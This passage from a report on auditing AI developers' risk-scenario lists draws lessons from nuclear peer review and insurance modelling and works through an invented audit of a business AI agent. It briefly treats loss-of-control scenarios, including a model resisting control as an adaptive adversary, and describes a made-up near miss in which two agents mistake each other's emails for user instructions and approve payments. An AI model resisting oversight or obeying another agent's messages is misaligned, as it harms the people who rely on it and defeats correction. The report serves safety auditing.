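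The argument from decision theory rules out a single correct figure for the missing risk, but one can still show that a particular figure is too low. An analyst who enters 0.1% for surprises in a field where one accident in ten has been a surprise needs to explain the difference.

Only the argument about adversaries also undermines a common kind of evidence, the share of attack routes or past incidents that a set covers. That share is almost worthless as a measure of risk where attackers can easily find gaps and switch to them. Capture-recapture has the same problem. It assumes that chance decides which scenarios the lists contain, and it estimates how many scenarios are missing when an attacker may need only one.

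Evidence about how hard gaps are to find is still useful. If several skilled teams, each with an attacker's tools and a month to work, fail to find an unlisted route, attackers with similar skills and less time will probably fail too. This result is weak evidence about better-funded attackers, and it goes out of date as attackers' tools improve. But it bears on the premise the argument depends on, that an opponent can find the gap.

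## Auditing scenario coverage at an AI developer

Nobody can prove that an AI developer's scenario set is complete, but an auditor can judge whether it is good enough for a particular decision. Nuclear regulators and insurers routinely make similar judgements using risk models they know are incomplete, and they have developed ways to deal with what the models leave out.

### Peer review of nuclear risk models

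Before the owner of an American nuclear plant uses its risk model to justify a change, such as testing some equipment less often, outside specialists usually review the model. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) calls for them to compare the model with a published standard, question its assumptions, and walk through the plant to check that the model matches it. Reviewers should not assess any part that they or their direct supervisor worked on. They should also have experience doing this kind of analysis, not just reviewing it. The regulator's staff can then concentrate on the key assumptions and the problems the reviewers raised.

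The guidance lists natural and human-caused hazards that analysts have to address. They can drop a hazard if a deliberately pessimistic calculation shows that it would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. The rule is clear but applies to one hazard at a time, so an auditor should check each exclusion and also add up the core damage frequencies of all the excluded hazards.

A reactor's risk model sometimes lacks a whole area, such as accidents during shutdown. The owner can then use a worst-case calculation to show that the missing area doesn't matter, or limit what it uses the model for. The second option would suit AI well. For example, a developer with no scenarios for agents that can make payments could release its agent without access to payments.

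Neither option helps with hazards that nobody has recognised. For these, NRC guidance on uncertainty includes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. An earlier NRC draft also mentions factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for modelling, which is a fair description of many loss-of-control scenarios.

The process has not always worked as intended. Anderson (2018), an adviser at the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the regulator a draft of the industry's guide to peer review with the regulator's comments still in the margins. Under the draft, owners assess their own models against the standard before the reviewers arrive for a one-week visit. In one comment, the regulator praised this description but complained that the few self-assessments so far had "simply given the licensee's grade for itself". In another, it suggested that if reviews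 were still striving for consistency after almost 20 years, something might be fundamentally wrong.

A working group at the NRC (2014) also noted the lack of explicit guidance on how to close findings. The 2020 guidance endorses a process in which independent assessors check that the owner has resolved each one. An AI audit would need such a check from the start, because a developer could otherwise add a missing scenario to its list and do nothing about it.

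### Perils missing from insurers' models

Insurers use computer models to estimate their losses from natural catastrophes. In 2011 some of their largest losses came from events that the models left out. Latchman (2014) recalls that models of Japanese earthquakes were well established, but none of the widely available ones included the tsunami that followed the Tohoku earthquake. There was no commercial model for that year's floods in Thailand. Anyone comparing a list of perils with a list of models could have noticed that the flood model was missing, but would have missed the tsunami because Japanese earthquakes appeared to be covered.

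In 2014 the Association of British Insurers published a guide to such "non-modelled" risks. The association treats errors in a model's output as a separate problem, which insurers address by validating the model's accuracy, according to Insurance Day's *Culture shift needed to benefit fully from new catastrophe modelling technologies*. An AI audit should likewise distinguish missing scenarios from inaccurate measurements. A developer could accurately measure how much its model helps an amateur make a pathogen, yet have no scenario in which somebody uses the model without its filters.

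Insurers also have to acknowledge the gap in their reports. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022), which supervises British insurers, drafted reporting instructions with a separate column for non-modelled natural catastrophes, next to perils such as US hurricanes and UK floods. This column resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, except that a supervisor asks for the entry.

Insurance Day's *Non modelled loss and cat modelling* explains that insurers typically set aside capital conservatively for risks they can't quantify, so modelling an omitted risk can reduce the capital they need. An AI developer has no comparable reason to look for omissions, and finding one may delay a release. A regulator could create such a reason by requiring wider safety margins wherever an auditor finds a gap. However, this would work only for gaps that somebody has noticed, and it would also reward a bad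 model that happens to give a low risk estimate.

### Setting up the audit

The following example illustrates the rest of the procedure. The developer, scenarios and figures are all invented. The developer plans to release an AI agent that works inside business customers' computer systems, where it can read files, send email and make payments.

The auditor first defines the audit's scope and the decision it will inform. The audit covers this version of the agent, with these three kinds of access, for one year. Harm counts as a catastrophe if it reaches at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whether from one incident or thousands of small ones. The developer can release the agent in full, release it without payment access, or hold it back.

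How complete a list of scenarios must be depends on the decision it informs. Enforcing a safety threshold requires a more complete list than choosing between precautions does, and someone also has to set the threshold. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This seems better than letting the developer or the auditor decide how much risk the public should bear.

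Next, the developer freezes its list by giving the auditor a dated copy, together with every scenario it considered and rejected. For each entry, it must specify who or what starts the chain of events, what access they have, which steps follow and how people are harmed. The frozen list has 40 scenarios.

The auditor then commissions a second list from an outside team that meets the criteria for independence and has not seen the first. The team should also use a different method from the developer's. The developer's staff produced their list by discussing threats with experts, so the outside team applies STPA to its own diagram of the agent, the staff and the customers. The team also builds a grid of attackers, targets and attack methods, and produces 50 scenarios in total.

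Drawing up a second list takes substantial work, but little compared with developing a leading AI model. In the British defence project, Caseley and colleagues recorded about 350 hours per contractor, or about nine weeks' work for one person, for drawing up a preliminary hazard list, setting safety criteria and writing the first safety case. An AI system with more uses and more potential attackers would probably take longer.

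### Matching the lists

Two raters match the scenarios separately, without knowing which list each entry came from. The defence project's auditors sorted their comparisons into four classes: entries with equivalent wording, entries with clearly the same meaning, entries that corresponded to several on the other list, and entries with no match. The first two classes took very little time, and the third caused the most difficulty.

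The auditor of the AI agent sets two rules in advance for deciding whether two scenarios match. Under the strict rule, they match only if the same precautions would work against both. Under the loose rule, they match if they describe broadly the same kind of event.

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 25 | 32 |
| Different scenarios found | 65 | 58 |
| Estimated total | 80 | 62.5 |
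| Estimated number on neither list | 15 | 4.5 |
| Share of the outside team's list that the developer had | 50% | 64% |

The auditor can safely conclude without a formula that the developer's list had substantial gaps. Even under the loose rule, the outside team found 18 scenarios that the developer didn't have.

The auditor can't conclude that the combined list is nearly complete. It contains an estimated 93% of the total under the loose rule, with 4.5 scenarios missing, and 81% under the strict rule, with 15 missing. Averaging the two estimates would hide this disagreement. Chance adds further uncertainty. With lists of this length, the number missing could plausibly be between none and about ten under the loose rule, or between almost none and about 30 under the strict one. Both estimates of the number missing will also be too low if the teams share blind spots.

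It is more useful to examine the seven matches that cause the difference between the estimates. In one, the developer's scenario is "an employee uses the agent to steal money" and the outside team's is "a criminal takes over an employee's account and uses the agent to steal money". A payment limit would work against both, but better login security would stop only the criminal. If the developer relies on login security, these are different scenarios, as the strict rule treats them. If the auditor can't settle most of the seven this way, the higher estimate is the safer basis for deciding whether to keep searching.

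### From omissions to a decision

The auditor also needs events that neither team has used, so it collects 12 reports of near misses directly from the few hundred customers in the developer's trial of the agent. Nine match a scenario on the developer's frozen list, and two match only the outside team's list. The twelfth matches neither. In that case, two companies' agents exchanged emails, each mistook the other's messages for instructions from its own user, and they approved a series of payments before a bank intervened.

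The developer's list covered 9 of these 12 near misses (75%), but with so few events, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The list included only half of the outside team's scenarios, which is consistent with this result because near misses are mostly common kinds of event, which are easier to think of.

Under the strict rule, the developer's list now has 26 known omissions, 25 from the outside team and one from the near misses. The auditor sorts them by their effect on the decision.

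| Effect on the decision | Omissions | Example | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | An employee tells the agent to copy every customer record, but a download limit stops it | Add the scenario and the precaution to its list |
| Release needs a new condition | 7 | The agent deletes a hospital's backups to free up storage | Require a person to approve deletions |
| Release must exclude payments | 2 | Two companies' agents approve each other's payments | Withhold access to payments until it has a solution |

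The 17 omitted scenarios in the top row need another check, because the same precaution may be preventing several of them. If the download limit is all that stops 11 of them, a single fault in it would expose the developer to all 11 at once. The auditor should therefore test that limit before accepting that the omissions don't matter.

Nuclear reviewers can treat a requirement as met despite a few isolated oversights, if the owner corrects them or shows that they are irrelevant. That rule is reasonable for judging the quality of a calculation, but it would be a poor one for judging scenario coverage, because a single overlooked scenario could be the catastrophe that occurs.

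The auditor then publishes its finding that the scenario set supports releasing the agent without payments once the developer has met the seven conditions. The report gives the scope, both matching rules, both estimates, the result for the near misses, and the number of omissions in each row. It explains that the estimates count scenarios but don't measure their likelihood, exclude anything neither team could have thought of, and are a poor guide to what an attacker looking for a gap might find. The developer can publish a reply, but someone outside its staff should confirm that it has met the conditions.

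### When to reopen the audit

The finding applies to the agent as it was during the audit. The participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update, not just the calendar. For the invented agent, the auditor could name these triggers:

- tests show that the underlying model can do something dangerous that it couldn't do before;
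- the developer gives the agent a new tool, or gives a new group of people access to it;
- the developer removes or weakens a precaution that the finding relied on;
- an incident or a newly documented attack matches no scenario on the combined list.

Developers will be tempted to describe a major change as a minor one, so the auditor should decide which changes are major. The NRC has a similar problem with plant models, and distinguishes "maintenance" from an "upgrade", such as using a method new to that plant's model. An upgrade needs another peer review before the owner relies on it, but the reviewers look only at what has changed. An AI audit could work the same way, so that adding one tool wouldn't require two complete new lists.

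An expiry date is a useful backstop in case nobody notices a trigger. Owners of some newer American reactors have to upgrade their risk models at least every four years. For a leading AI developer, six months would be more sensible.

### Which methods to use

The invented audit combined several methods because none of them does everything an auditor needs.

| Method | Finds new scenarios? | Gives a measure? | Can be independent of the developer? | Holds up against an adaptive adversary? | Tested? |
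|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hazard identification | Yes, within the system description | Only the share of prompts answered | Yes, if outsiders draw the description | Partly | Yes, in hospitals and process plants |
| Morphological analysis | Yes, as new combinations | Only the share of combinations examined | Yes | Partly, if the grid includes the attacker's options | Long use, but little evidence on coverage |
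| Pre-mortem | Yes, especially what staff already suspect | No, unless people write separate lists | Only partly, since it relies on staff | Weakly | A few experiments, one against a real case |
| Horizon scanning | Yes, from outside developments | Only the share of topics that later mattered | Yes | Partly, as a warning of new tools | Follow-ups of hits, but rarely of misses |
| Independent red team | Yes | Yes, if it writes a blind list | Yes | Best of these, given an attacker's tools and time | Partly, and it has added scenarios at AI developers |
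| Capture-recapture and missing mass | No | Yes, the number unseen or the chance of a new one | Only if the lists are | No | Thoroughly in software, rarely on hazards |
| Withheld events | Yes, a few | Yes, the share covered | Yes, if the developer doesn't choose the events | No | Yes, on a small scale in industry |

The value of each method also depends on the kind of scenario. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each method, because nobody has compared all seven methods on AI.

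| Method | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hazard identification | Fair | Very good | Good for human oversight, weak for the model's own behaviour |
| Morphological analysis | Good | Fair | Weak |
| Pre-mortem | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Horizon scanning | Good | Weak | Fair |
| Independent red team | Very good | Good | Good |
| Capture-recapture and missing mass | Weak | Fair | Weak |
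| Withheld events | Fair | Very good | Weak, except for near misses |

For misuse, an independent red team should come first, because its members can search for gaps as an attacker would. A grid also works well, because analysts can list attackers, targets and methods fairly easily. In cybersecurity they can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, although Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Horizon scanning can reveal new tools before attackers use them widely. Structured methods and pre-mortems are better at finding weak points inside the company than at identifying who would exploit them. Reviewing past events can cover criminals who repeat what works, but not a government planning its first attack. Overlap estimates are a poor guide here, because an attacker may need only one missing scenario.

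The traditional methods work best for accidents. Staff can describe how people use the system, nobody is trying to cause a failure that isn't on the list, and minor incidents are common enough to test the list against. A pre-mortem is worth adding because it takes little effort and staff often know which shortcuts their colleagues take. Outside teams should include customers' employees, because they see failures that the developer doesn't. A grid can reveal unlucky coincidences, and overlap estimates are at least reasonable if the teams have different backgrounds. Horizon scanning adds less, since most accidents will come from the way people already use the system.

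Loss of control is the hardest category to check for completeness. STPA can show where people might fail to notice a problem or lack the authority to shut a model down, but it can't reveal what a model might do for reasons nobody understands. A grid has the same limitation, because analysts don't know which dimensions matter. Pre-mortems can bring out staff's private doubts, horizon scans can find new research results, and an outside team can challenge the assumptions behind the list. But most specialists have read the same papers, so a large overlap between their lists is weak evidence that the lists are complete. Auditors can test the list only against near misses, since there are no past catastrophes, and a model that resists control could act as an adaptive adversary. An auditor can report omissions in this category, but shouldn't give a percentage for coverage.

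### Practical obstacles

An auditor needs extensive access. Caseley and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence normally negotiates access to all design documentation for its independent safety auditors. A regulator or a large customer could demand the same from an AI developer. Documents aren't enough, which is why nuclear reviewers also walk through the plant. An AI auditor could do the equivalent by logging in through every route, including those for contractors and staff, and checking which safeguards are running. This would have had a good chance of revealing that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms.

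Some details are too dangerous to publish. The workshop participants favoured several tiers of disclosure, with general findings for the public and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive. For scenario lists, the numbers are probably less sensitive than the contents. Publishing that a developer missed four biological scenarios is harmless, but the steps in those scenarios could help an attacker. If specialists see only the scenarios in their own field, at least one auditor should see the whole list to catch missing scenarios that span fields, such as a cyberattack on a laboratory.

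Developers may also hesitate to write a scenario down before they have a precaution against it, because the document could be used against them in court. Jackson and colleagues report support for "safe harbour" rules, which would protect companies that disclose risks in good faith. Such rules seem worthwhile if they protect the disclosure but not a developer that identifies a danger and then ignores it.

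The workshop participants thought that meaningful risk estimates require both deep knowledge of a field, such as biology, and an understanding of AI development, and that very few people have both. An auditor can instead pair a biologist with an AI specialist. Formal qualifications won't settle every doubt. The NRC found that questions about reviewers' expertise occasionally arose even though the industry had clear standards and called for reviewers' résumés in the final report.

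A small pool of auditors makes conflicts of interest more likely. Nuclear reviewers include staff from companies that own other plants, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and they compete fiercely. A reviewer from a rival might learn trade secrets, or go easy on a company that will review the rival next year. The workshop participants agreed that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest research into assigning auditors at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Random assignment needs a large enough pool, so a regulator may first have to pay to train more auditors.

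A developer may pad its list to look thorough. Suppose the invented developer adds 40 trivial scenarios that the outside team doesn't have. Its list doubles to 80, but it still has only 25 of the outside team's 50 scenarios, so its share stays at 50%. The padding makes the developer look worse, because it raises the estimated total from 80 to 160 and the estimated number of scenarios on neither list from 15 to 55. The outside team could also add trivial scenarios to make the developer look careless. The raters should therefore remove trivial scenarios from both lists before matching them, and the auditor should pay the team a fixed fee instead of a sum for each omission it finds.

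Vague entries are a more effective way to cheat. If the developer adds five entries such as "criminals misuse the agent", and each matches four scenarios that only the outside team had, its share rises from 50% to 90%. If each entry could match only one scenario, the share would rise only to 60%. The strict rule would probably prevent any increase, because no specific precaution follows from "criminals misuse the agent".
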